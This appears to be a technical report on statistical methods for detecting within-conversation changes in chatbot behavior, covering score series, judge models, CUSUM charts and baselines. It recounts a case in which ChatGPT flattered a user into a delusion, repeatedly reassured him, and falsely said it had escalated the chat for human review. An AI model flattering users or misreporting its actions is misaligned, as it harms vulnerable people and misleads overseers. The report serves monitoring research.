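# Statistical Methods for Detecting Changes in Model Behavior During a Conversation

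## What a change of regime in a conversation is

The large language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT generates each reply from the conversation so far. Its behavior can therefore change as the conversation grows, even if nobody modifies the model. For example, later replies may flatter the user more than earlier ones did, or abandon a role that the developer assigned. The core ideas behind statistical methods for detecting such changes are decades older than chatbots. These methods give each reply a numerical score and test whether the pattern of scores has changed.

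One of the best documented cases of such a change is a conversation that Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, had with ChatGPT in May 2025. It lasted 300 hours over 21 days and ran to more than 5,000 exchanges, according to a New York Times analysis that DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks began by asking for a simple explanation of pi. The conversation moved on to physics, and he remarked that current ways of modeling the world seemed two-dimensional. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one of the experts who read the transcript for the newspaper, called this a turning point, where replies she had found "pretty straightforward and accurate" became flattering. Brooks came to believe that he had found a formula that could take down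 the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later went through the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT told Brooks it had escalated the conversation for human review, which it had no means of doing. Adler also ran the messages through classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released in research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming the user's uniqueness.

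Those percentages are alarming, but they would stay the same if someone shuffled the messages. They are consistent both with a chatbot that agreed with everything from the first minute and with one that started out sober and changed on the first afternoon. Toner's claim of a turning point depends on the order of the messages, and it rests on an expert's reading. The statistical problem is to test such a claim using scores, by determining whether the behavior changed, at which turn, and how easily ordinary variation could have produced the same pattern.

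### Scores, regimes and change points

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. A human reader or, more often, a *judge* (a second language model instructed to do the scoring) gives each turn a number for one behavior, and the numbers in order form the *score series*. The following invented series gives scores from 0 to 10 for deference, the tendency to go along with the user.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
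|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The mean deference score is 2 over the first six turns and 5 over the last six. We assume a standard deviation of 1 within each half, which is close to the observed spread. A *regime* is a stretch of turns over which the scores follow one stable statistical pattern, here a fixed mean and spread. The *change point* is the first turn of a new regime, here turn 7. Scores can vary a lot within a regime. For example, deference triples from 1 at turn 4 to 3 at turn 5, though both turns belong to the first regime.

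The series contains a sudden step. If deference had instead risen by a third of a point per turn, it would have ended at about the same level by *drift*, a gradual movement with no single turn at which the behavior switches. If only turn 7 had scored high and the scores had then fallen back to around 2, turn 7 would be an *outlier*, a single score out of line with its neighbors. An odd request or a judge's mistake can cause one. Several high turns in a row followed by a return to the old level are a temporary excursion, in which the behavior did change and then changed back. A conversation can also alternate between regimes, for example with deferential replies whenever the user sounds upset and neutral ones otherwise. A list of change points alone would miss the main fact, that the same two regimes keep recurring.

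Distinguishing these shapes matters because a method that tests only for steps will usually detect one even when the series only slopes.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (first circulated as *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*). They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own standing instruction, such as always to reply in French, and checked at every round how well one copy still followed its instruction. (Their "round" is what this report calls a turn; they use "turn" for a single message.) Averaged over 200 conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, compliance fell markedly within eight rounds, and the chatbot gradually began following its partner's instruction instead. The models are now old, and the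 averaged curve doesn't show whether individual conversations changed gradually or suddenly, since sudden breaks at different rounds would also average out to a smooth decline.

More recent work suggests that conversations do settle into recognizable states. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between models on controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies started in a region of text space common to all the models, then moved toward a region characteristic of that model. Repeated runs ended in comparable places. However, the strongest evidence is about where debates end, which doesn't establish that scores stay stable over a stretch of turns.

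### Changed compared with what?

"The chatbot's behavior changed" can answer at least three different questions, and evidence for one of them often gets used for another.

The narrowest question is whether a conversation changed relative to its own start. The early turns serve as a *reference period*, from which the analyst estimates a *baseline*, a description of normal scores against which to judge later ones. In the example, the reference period is the first six turns. A long enough series of scores can support a claim about the conversation it came from. Li and colleagues remark that no single conversation can yield statistically significant results, which is true for their purpose of measuring how prone a chatbot is to drift in general.

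Change detection can't show that the start of a conversation was normal. A chatbot that flatters the user from the first turn to the last gives it no change to detect. Earlier chats may also affect the start of a new one. A few months before Brooks's conversation, OpenAI had introduced a memory feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's previous chats.

Whether a conversation is unusual among similar conversations is a separate question that requires a baseline built from other people's transcripts. In Ko and Geiping's self-debates, moving away from the start was normal, so a large change there would be unremarkable. The normal amount of change also depends on the type of conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked three open models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, measuring how far each model's internal activity moved from its usual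 assistant character. The models stayed close to that character in coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. A shift that is typical of a therapy-like conversation might therefore warrant an alarm in a coding one.

It is hard to find the right comparison group. The logs most like Brooks's are probably those in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which cover 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 70 percent of the chatbot messages in those logs showed sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise. Brooks's ChatGPT might look quite ordinary by comparison, but that group is the wrong standard for ordinary behavior. The median conversation in those logs also has only 14 messages, or about seven turns,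 so it can't be used to predict what happens at turn 3,000.

An apparent change in the model may also reflect only a change in the user's requests. Users routinely switch topics in mid-conversation, as *Beyond Continuity* (2026) points out, and a reply to a confession of loneliness will score differently from a reply about spreadsheets. From the user's latest message alone, Lu and colleagues could predict much of where the next reply would fall on their measure (R², the share of variance explained, was between 0.53 and 0.77), but they could hardly predict how the score would change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. The low R² for the change supports this less than it seems to, because the change also depends on the user's previous message, which the regression left out. But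 the higher R² for position is enough to show that many apparent changes of regime could be changes of subject.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, so "the model changed" has to mean something like "the same request would now get a different kind of reply." The direct test is to repeat the request. At every round, Li and colleagues replaced the user's message with a fixed probe question and generated a fresh answer, which left the original conversation undisturbed. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, put the same questions to models before and after a task. GPT-5's stated beliefs on moral dilemmas and safety queries shifted by 54.7 percent after ten rounds of debate. Its stated political positions shifted by only 1.7 percent after it searched for and read political material for a research task.

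The New York Times ran a similar test on Brooks's conversation, giving excerpts to two other chatbots, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asking for the next reply. At every point tested, both responded much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks described the discovery to Gemini in a new conversation, Gemini put the chance that it was true near zero. The accumulated conversation seems to explain much of the difference, though the requests were also worded differently. An analyst who has only a transcript and no access to the model can't run such tests and has to adjust for the requests statistically.

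### The alarm as a stopping rule

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives the problem a general mathematical form. Each completed interaction is a triple Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ): the prompt or context, the model's response, and any feedback from the user or a tool that follows. The score is

Sₜ = φₜ(Xₜ, Fₜ₋₁),

where Fₜ₋₁ stands for everything observed before turn t and φₜ is the scoring rule. The score may thus depend on earlier turns. A rule for self-contradiction has to, since a reply can only contradict something that came before it. It may not depend on later ones.

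Writing Z₁, Z₂, … for the scores under watch, Xie defines the alarm time as

τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b}.

The alarm goes off at the first turn when W, a running summary of the evidence, exceeds a threshold b. A *false alarm* is one that goes off when no change has occurred. The *detection delay* is the number of turns from the change point to the alarm.

The crudest choice of W is the latest score alone. On the example series, a threshold of 4 then gives an alarm at turn 7, the change point, with no delay. A threshold of 5 delays the alarm by two turns, to turn 9, when the first score of 6 appears. A threshold of 2 gives a false alarm at turn 2.

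The threshold of 4 looks perfect only because the series is short and tidy. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 3.5, halfway between the two regimes, about 6.7 percent of turns will exceed it without any change in regime. A conversation as long as Brooks's would produce more than 300 false alarms. Better choices of W add up evidence over several turns, so that a run of moderately high scores counts more than a single spike.

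In the simplest version of the theory, the scores are independent and follow one distribution, F₀, before an unknown change time κ and another, F₁, from then on. Conversations break the independence assumption because neighboring turns tend to have similar scores even when nothing has changed (*autocorrelation*). For example, a 5 is less surprising after a 4 than after a 1. Xie therefore suggests that the more relevant change is in the distribution of the score given what came before. The article is a discussion piece without experiments, and it leaves the user to choose φ, W and b, which is where most of the practical difficulty lies.

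### Finished transcripts, live conversations and new model versions

Someone who reads the example series after the conversation has ended can see that the scores stayed high after turn 7, but someone watching live has only six low scores and a single 5 at that point. That 5 could be an outlier, the start of an excursion or the start of a new regime. The only way to find out is to wait for more scores, which delays detection.

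Analyzing a finished transcript and monitoring a live conversation call for different methods and produce different errors. With a finished transcript, the analyst can use the turns on both sides of a suspected change, but may report a change that never happened or place a real one several turns too early or too late. A live monitor can use only the turns so far and must determine after each one whether to raise an alarm, so the main concerns are false alarms and detection delay.

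Adler's criticism of OpenAI is a claim about live monitoring, but his evidence is a finished transcript. In an interview with Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, he said that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the over-validation, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The claim is very plausible for Brooks's conversation, where agreement in 85 percent of messages would have set off almost any alarm rule early. But a company with hundreds of millions of users would also need to know how often the same rule would go off in harmless conversations, which can't be determined from one man's transcript.

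OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. That concerns change between model versions, not within a conversation. In April 2025, a month before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI released an update so obsequious that users complained, and within days the company said it had reverted it. A change between versions affects conversations held after the release date and can appear as readily at turn 1 as at turn 100, whereas a change within a conversation depends on how far the conversation has gone, whatever the date. Xie's alarm rule covers both if t counts turns for changes within a conversation and successive interactions across the whole service for changes between versions.

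If the model is updated during a three-week conversation, the score series may contain a step unrelated to anything the user or the chatbot wrote. The analyst can't identify this cause from the scores alone, but can find it with a record of which model version produced each reply. Without that record, the analyst can check whether other people's conversations shifted on the same day.

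## Turning a transcript into a series of scores

Change-detection methods take scores as input, not the transcript, so they cannot detect a change that the scorer missed or distinguish a real change from one that the scorer created. The analyst therefore has to choose a behavior, a unit of text, a scorer and a scale before applying any statistics.

### Which behavior

The behavior should be narrow enough that two readers of the same reply would give it about the same score. "Sycophancy" covers praise, agreement with false claims and failure to object, which may not change together. Labels can also be vaguer than they sound. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) compared GPT-4's labels for persuasive strategies (logical, emotional or based on credibility) with a human's. Cohen's kappa was 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A change point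 in labels like those would be hard to trust. A score for one behavior also can't substitute for a score for another, since replies can stay coherent while their accuracy falls sharply.

Giving the model a personality questionnaire at intervals and tracking its answers may not show whether its behavior has changed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026) tested 25 models on 300 items built around what language models do instead of around human traits, and the answers still didn't predict behavior.

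*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) offers the more direct evidence for change detection because it compares changes in questionnaire scores with changes in decisions. Eight models playing personas answered a standard personality questionnaire before and after events in the persona's life, and also made decisions in concrete scenarios. The changes in questionnaire traits were fairly robust to rewording, with correlations of 0.825 to 0.956 between the original and paraphrased versions. However, their correlations with changes in the decisions were only 0.003 to 0.105. A questionnaire could therefore give a clear, repeatable change point at a turn where the model's behavior stayed the same.

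Probe questions have a similar limit, even when they leave the conversation undisturbed, because whether a model seems to have got worse can depend on which behavior the analyst scores. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of long coding sessions and asked the copies 25 questions about identity. After a long session, a model that had disclaimed any preferences in a fresh chat might name Python as its favorite language. The same long contexts made models break formatting rules in ordinary chat but made their tool calls more faithful when the original task continued, which Ding and colleagues attributed to the retained task information.

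### Which unit

A score can describe a token (a word or piece of a word), a turn, a block of turns or the whole conversation. A single score for the whole conversation can't show a change within it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, found that conversations with nearly the same overall intensity of a behavior differed greatly in how that behavior developed from turn to turn.

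Scoring each token gives the most data points, but neighboring tokens belong to the same sentence and are far from independent, so a 300-token reply doesn't contain 300 separate pieces of evidence about deference. Analysts therefore usually average token-level measurements within each reply. Taking the extreme value instead, such as the lowest token confidence, makes the score depend on reply length, because a longer reply has more chances to contain an extreme value.

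Averaging scores over blocks of turns reduces noise but loses the exact location of a change. In blocks of three, the example series from the previous section (2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 1, 5, 4, 6, 5, 4, 6) has means of 2.33, 1.67, 5 and 5. The step is still obvious, but the analyst can place it only at the start of a block. Blocks of four give means of 2, 3.25 and 5.25, which look like steady drift because the middle block includes turns from both before and after the change.

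The turn is usually the best compromise for chat. It can be too coarse for agentic work, where a single request may set off hundreds of actions, and a fixed number of actions may be a better unit.

### Which scorer

| Scorer | Access needed | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Text | Almost none | Misses paraphrases, counts quotations |
| Trained classifier | Text, plus labeled examples for training | Low per turn | Unreliable on text unlike its training examples |
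| Judge | Text | At least one model call per turn | Sways with context, instructions and style |
| Embedding distance | Text | Low | Responds to topic as well as behavior |
| Token statistics | Text for word counts; output probabilities for confidence | Low | Hard to tie to a particular behavior |
| Activation projection | Internals of the chatbot, or of an open model that rereads the transcript | Low once the activations exist | Mixes behavior with topic |

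Phrase matching is underrated for behaviors with a stock wording. Counting replies that contain "I don't have preferences" takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but the count drops to zero if the model merely starts phrasing the disclaimer differently.

An *embedding* turns a text into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The analyst can score a reply by its distance from the first reply or from example texts. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) uses example texts, subtracting a reply's similarity to examples of unwanted behavior from its similarity to examples of wanted behavior. Over four rounds of revision, its accuracy in ranking deviating cases above normal ones rose from 0.51, about chance level, to 0.92 out of 1. Most of the gain came from choosing better examples, not from a better embedding model. The test set had only 100 synthetic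 prompts and was reused throughout the revisions, so 0.92 is probably an overestimate.

Token statistics do not take meaning into account. One example is the probability that the model assigned to each token it produced, which is a rough measure of confidence. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found that instructions to state falsehoods sometimes shifted this measure, upward in some models and downward in others. An alarm triggered only by falling confidence would therefore miss the upward shifts.

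Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a more elaborate token statistic, *bi-predictability*:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

In the dialogues, S is the conversation so far, A is the model's reply, and S′ is the next message. H is entropy, the unpredictability of the tokens in each. MI is mutual information, the amount by which knowing S and A reduces uncertainty about S′. P can't exceed one half. A sudden rise or fall in P suggests that the exchange has lost its usual structure.

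To test this, they had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, converse with three larger models. The experiments covered 4,574 turns in 34 combinations of test, partner and settings. In some tests they inserted a contradiction, a change of topic or a non sequitur (such as a remark about yesterday's sandwich) at turns 31, 46, 61, 76 and 91. P detected the disruptions in every trial.

A perfect detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, which they don't report for the dialogues. The planted sentences also changed the conversation but not the model, so the test shows that P reacts to surprising messages but not that it can detect a chatbot becoming deferential. P correlated significantly with an embedding-based similarity score in 29 of the 34 combinations, but with a judge's ratings of quality in only 15. In live monitoring, a reply also can't be scored until the other party has answered,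 because S′ is the next message.

Activation projections use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To measure how assistant-like a reply is, Lu and colleagues had each model play up to 275 characters and averaged its activations for each one. They then took the direction from the average character to the ordinary assistant. A reply's score is its position along that direction, averaged over its tokens. Together, the main directions in which the characters varied accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations on real chats. Much of the rest probably reflects what the replies were about.

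*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* applied a similar technique to 2,940 simulated conversations with the open model Gemma-2-27B-it. The simulated users had contrasting styles, such as ironic or diplomatic, and the model took on the user's style without being told to. The contrasts had a Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) of 3.4 to 6.4, compared with 3 for the step in the example series. Differences were significant in 54 to 94 percent of conversation topics after correction for multiple testing. Simple text features and a separate judge showed that the shift was visible in the replies as well as in the activations.

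These large effects come from comparing conversations whose users were deliberately given opposite personalities. A shift within one conversation with an ordinary user is likely to be much smaller and harder to detect. When the users had no assigned personality, the topic category alone explained 53 to 64 percent of the variance in the scores, so here too a change of subject could look like a change in the model.

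A *linear probe* learns its direction from labeled examples. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained theirs on about 100 synthetic conversations per class, using activations from Llama-3.2-3B. Llama didn't generate any part of the conversations being scored, so the technique also works on transcripts from closed chatbots. In dialogues between language models, the probe separated successful from unsuccessful persuasion perfectly by the second-to-last message. In conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, it did best at messages 8, 10 and 12 out of about 20, around the point where people typically decided whether to donate.

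Individual trajectories were less reliable. In one failed appeal, the estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when the listener refused, as it should, but then jumped at messages 19 and 20, when the persuader and listener wished each other a nice day. The probe had scored politeness as persuasion, and a change-point method would have marked the goodbye as a new regime.

Judges are the most flexible scorers, since scoring a different behavior only takes a new instruction. They often make one kind of mistake more than the other. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, Gemini 3 Flash labeled the replies and two authors independently labeled 300 of them. When Gemini marked a reply as pushing back or referring the user elsewhere, one author agreed 85 percent of the time and the other 92 percent. But Gemini found only 29 and 34 percent of the replies they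 marked that way, so it recorded roughly a third as much pushback as either author. At that rate, a fall in real pushback from 40 to 10 percent of replies would look like a fall from about 14 to 3 percent, and detecting this smaller fall takes several times as many turns.

The main test of a judge is whether it agrees with human readers, but easier checks can catch gross failures first. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), a study of dependence in emotional-support dialogues, tested its judge on positive and negative controls, which are cases where the right answer is known in advance. It also compared the judge with a fixed formula that uses no language model.

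### What the judge reads

A judge that reads the whole conversation before scoring turn 12 may give a score that partly describes turns 1 to 11. Some studies rate the accumulated conversation by design. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models held an 18-turn conversation, and judges rated all the turns so far after turns 6, 12 and 18. This is a reasonable way to test whether a persona holds up overall, but turns 1 to 12 make up two thirds of the material for the last rating.

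Suppose a judge rated the example conversation this way, and each rating equaled the average deference so far. The ratings would be 2 at turn 6, 2.4 at turn 7, 3 at turn 9 and 3.5 at turn 12, so a sudden step of 3 points would appear as a gradual rise of 1.5. A milder form of the same error, in which each score depends partly on the one before, also adds autocorrelation that the behavior doesn't have.

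Context can also make the scores change when the chatbot's behavior has not. After reading ten turns of an increasingly emotional conversation, a judge may be biased toward seeing the chatbot give way and score a neutral reply as deferential. Even without this bias, the judge's task changes as the transcript grows, because it has one earlier turn to consider at turn 2 and 99 at turn 100.

Later text can be just as misleading. Jaipersaud and colleagues' probe became less accurate when they gave it text from beyond the midpoint of each charity conversation, because small talk and practical details followed the decision. Accuracy also fell when they prompted the language model directly. The probe was nearly perfect when they scored turns without context.

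The best protection is to score blind. The analyst cuts the transcript into turns or short segments, removes turn numbers and dates, mixes in segments from other conversations, shuffles everything and scores each segment in a fresh request. The analyst then puts the scores back in order. The judge can still make mistakes, but information about earlier turns can't create a trend in its scores. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), which tested chatbots on simulated people seeking help, used part of this procedure. It scored every item in a separate request, with identical prompts and no label for the experimental condition.

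Shuffling fails where the text reveals its position ("as we discussed yesterday") or where the behavior can't be judged without context. Self-contradiction is the clearest case. The judge in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reads the history up to a given line and lists the same speaker's earlier lines that conflict with it. The chance of finding a conflict rises through the conversation even if the speaker's behavior doesn't change, because later lines have more predecessors to contradict. If each pair of lines has an independent 1 percent chance of conflicting, the chance of at least one conflict is about 4 percent at the speaker's fifth line and 39 percent at the fiftieth. Comparing each line with a fixed number of earlier ones removes this trend.

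The same compromise works for other behaviors. The judge sees the turn being scored and, say, the four turns before it, and is told to score only the last. *When Chatbots Accommodate* used a window of 4 turns, and used a second model to relabel a fifth of its dialogues with windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16. An analyst can test a suspected change point the same way. If it moves or disappears when the window grows, the context shown to the judge is probably responsible.

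The judge must also stay the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found a complete reversal in behavior from the same model endpoint (the address through which software calls a model) two months apart. A judge behind such an endpoint could change just as much. If it were updated between scoring the first and second halves of a conversation, the update would put a step in the series.

### How noise hides a shift

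Even an unbiased judge makes random errors. Suppose the behavior varies from turn to turn with standard deviation σ, and the judge adds an independent error with standard deviation τ. Variances add, so a shift of δ points amounts to

d = δ / √(σ² + τ²)

standard deviations of the observed scores. With σ = 1 and no judge error, a 1-point shift is 1 standard deviation. With a judge error of the same size, τ = 1, it's only 1/√2, or 0.71. The number of turns needed to detect a shift with a given confidence grows roughly as 1/d², so the noisy judge doubles it.

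Averaging the scores of m independent judges cuts the error variance to τ²/m. With four judges, d rises back up to 1/√1.25, or 0.89, and the required number of turns falls to 1.25 times the ideal. Adding more judges cannot raise d above 1, because the behavior's own variation remains.

In the example series, the standard deviation of 1 already includes the judge's errors. If those errors made up half the variance, perfect scoring would raise the step from 3 standard deviations to 4.2.

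The errors of real judges are rarely independent. If any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is τ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. With ρ = 0.5, four judges give a d of only 0.78, and infinitely many would give 0.82. Errors tend to be most correlated when the judges are repeated calls to one model. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) averages three separate calls for each open-ended answer, which reduces the randomness in the judge's output but doesn't correct any misreading the model makes every time. For its multiple-choice scenarios, the study avoids judge error entirely by assigning every option a score in advance.

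A bias shared by all the judges does little harm to change detection if it's constant. If they rate every reply a point too high, the difference between early and late turns is still right, unless the scores hit the top of the scale. But a bias that depends on something that changes during the conversation can create a false shift. Suppose all four judges score long replies half a point too high for deference, and the replies get longer from turn 7 onward. Every judge's scores then show a half-point shift that never happened, and averaging the scores makes that shift look more certain.

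### Binary, ordinal and missing scores

Yes-or-no scores are easy to define but discard a lot of information. If the example judge had only marked whether deference reached 4, the series would be six zeros followed by six ones, a perfect step. With a threshold of 5, the second half would be 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, and the new regime would look intermittent.

Many behaviors are also rare enough that a binary series contains little information. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) coded users' messages to companion chatbots for signs of emotional overreliance. Of 114 transcripts, 72 had at least one sign, and the medians among those were 4 coded turns and 25 percent of the user's turns. If each turn independently had a 25 percent chance of being coded, any given run of six turns would have an 18 percent chance of containing no signs, so an analyst shouldn't read much into such a gap.

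Signs may also cluster. In the same transcripts, users who began sharing private matters often continued for several turns, which makes the independence assumption doubtful and long gaps even less surprising.

Other behaviors are absent at the start of a conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the humanlike behaviors it tracked first appeared after several turns. If every score in the reference period is zero, there is no spread to estimate normal variation from, so the baseline has to come from other conversations.

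Ordinal scales, such as 1 to 5, keep more detail, but their steps may not be equal. The move from 4 to 3 may be a much smaller change in behavior than the move from 2 to 1, yet an average treats them as the same. Written descriptions of each level help if they fit the unit being scored, so a rubric for single turns has to describe single turns. The rubric in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), which scores how well a simulated user stays in character, allows a 4 for at most one minor mismatch in the whole dialogue. Applied repeatedly to a growing transcript, that rule would push scores down even if mismatches occurred at a constant rate, because earlier mismatches still count.

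Some turns end up without a score. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Gemini's labels were missing for 6 of the 600 user and chatbot turns in the validation set. That is negligible if the failures are random, but they may not be. If a judge refuses to process messages about self-harm, for example, scores will be missing where a change in behavior would matter most.

Some turns also give the chatbot no opportunity to show the behavior. If the user only says "thanks," the chatbot has nothing to defer to, so the analyst should leave the score blank. A score of 0 would count as evidence of independence, and repeating the previous score would make the series look more stable than it was. The analyst should also keep the original turn numbers and accept the loss of precision. If the scores for turns 7 and 8 of the example were missing, the step would still be visible, but the new regime could have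 begun at turn 7, 8 or 9.

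## Establishing what normal variation looks like

Scores move during a conversation even when the model would still answer the same request in the same way. As the conversation progresses, users change topics, ask harder questions and shift their tone, and the model's earlier replies become part of its input. The analyst needs a baseline for this normal variation. Several methods can supply one, but most can hide real changes as well as prevent false alarms.

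### Averages by turn number

The simplest adjustment is to average the scores from a set of comparable conversations at each turn number, then subtract those averages from the scores of the conversation under study to get the *residuals*. The averages capture any usual trend, such as accuracy that declines from the first turn.

Suppose that in comparable conversations deference rises in a straight line, from 2 at turn 1 to 5 at turn 12. The example series then has these residuals:

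| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Expected | 2.00 | 2.27 | 2.55 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.91 | 4.18 | 4.45 | 4.73 | 5.00 |
| Residual | 0.00 | 0.73 | −0.55 | −1.82 | −0.09 | −2.36 | 1.36 | 0.09 | 1.82 | 0.55 | −0.73 | 1.00 |

One way to test for a change is a CUSUM, a running total of the evidence for one. At each turn it adds the residual rₜ minus a fixed allowance k, and it goes back to zero whenever it would turn negative:

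Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k), with C₀ = 0.

*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) describes the classical version, which sets the allowance at half the shift the analyst wants to detect, or 1.5 for the 3-point step in the example. With a constant baseline of 2, the total starts to climb at turn 7 and reaches 9 points by turn 12. With the rising baseline, it rises above zero only once, at turn 9, and never exceeds 0.32 points. Lowering the allowance to 0.5 raises that peak to only 1.8.

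The behavior changed by the same amount in both calculations. The adjustment removes the alarm because the residuals measure whether the conversation is unusual, not whether it changed. Going from 2 to 5 is normal in this comparison group. Part of the step remains in the residuals, which average 0.68 below zero before turn 7 and 0.68 above zero from then on, because this conversation jumped while the group average climbed steadily. The jump may also be normal, since conversations that jump at different turns can produce an average that climbs smoothly. An analyst who wants to know whether the chatbot became more deferential should therefore keep the unadjusted scores too.

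Some models' conversations normally end far from where they began. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's finding that more than 90 percent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in symbolic messages with a tiny vocabulary. Anthropic called this ending an *attractor state*, a pattern that conversations repeatedly settle into. A test that compared each conversation with its own opening would flag almost all of them, while a test that compared the conversations with one another would flag one that stayed on philosophy.

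Ko and Geiping's own debates show a milder version of this. The models still moved toward different end regions when both copies were neutral discussants instead of supporter and opponent, so the debating roles alone don't explain the movement. Their numerical evidence that the regions are distinct is weaker than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and treat a ratio above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance includes the spread of both models, so the ratio can't fall below 1, and two models with identical end regions would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated runs that ended in similar places are better evidence.

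Averages by turn number can also mislead because the mix of conversations changes as some of them end. Suppose half the conversations score a constant 2 and stop after turn 6, while the other half score a constant 5 and continue to turn 12. The average rises from 3.5 to 5 after turn 6, even though the score doesn't change in any conversation. This could easily happen with deference if users stay longer with a chatbot that agrees with them. Averaging only conversations that reached turn 12 avoids the false step, but in live monitoring there is no way to tell at turn 3 whether a conversation will last that long.

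### Topic, difficulty and the user

An average by turn number also treats turn 9 of one conversation as comparable with turn 9 of any other. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, tested the effect of length alone by giving three small open models the same 999 yes-or-no questions, either on their own or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 earlier turns, so that difficulty stayed constant. Phi-4-mini became more accurate with length regardless of what the earlier turns contained. Qwen2.5-7B became more accurate when the earlier turns were procedural exchanges with no real content but less accurate when they pushed it toward the wrong answer, so one curve for all conversations would have been wrong for Qwen in both cases.

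The usual remedy is a regression, fitted to other conversations, that predicts the score at each turn from what was going on at the time:

expected score = α + f(turn number) + β·(topic) + γ·(difficulty) + δ·(features of the user's message).

Difficulty could be the share of other models that fail the same question, and the features of the message could include its length or how upset the user sounds. If the effect of length depends on the type of conversation, as it did for Qwen, each type needs its own curve f. Ko and Geiping made a minimal adjustment for topic by subtracting the average embedding of all replies on a topic from the embedding of each reply on that topic. This works if there are many replies per topic, which is easy to arrange in an experiment but harder with ordinary chat logs.

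A good regression makes real changes easier to detect, as well as preventing false alarms. Lu and colleagues could predict 53 to 77 percent of the variance from the user's latest message. Removing that variance would reduce the standard deviation by 31 to 52 percent, so a given shift would be 1.5 to 2.1 times as large relative to the noise, provided that the regression didn't absorb the shift too.

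Hospitals have used this approach for years. If a surgeon's patients get sicker, the surgeon's results will get worse even if the quality of the surgery stays the same, and an ordinary CUSUM may signal because of the change in patients. Steiner and colleagues introduced a CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's preoperative risk, according to *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*.

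Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on cardiac surgery data and found that, even with risk adjustment, the number of false alarms depended on the mix of patients. There were fewer when the average risk was higher. A chatbot monitor tuned on coding sessions could likewise have a different false-alarm rate in therapy-like conversations, even if the regression predicts the average score correctly in both.

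The choice of baseline can also determine whether a chart signals a change. In *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons*, one surgeon's operating times stayed within limits on a conventional chart adjusted for the mix of cases, but the same operations gave four signals on the new "performance" chart, at the 52nd, 70th, 124th and 134th procedures.

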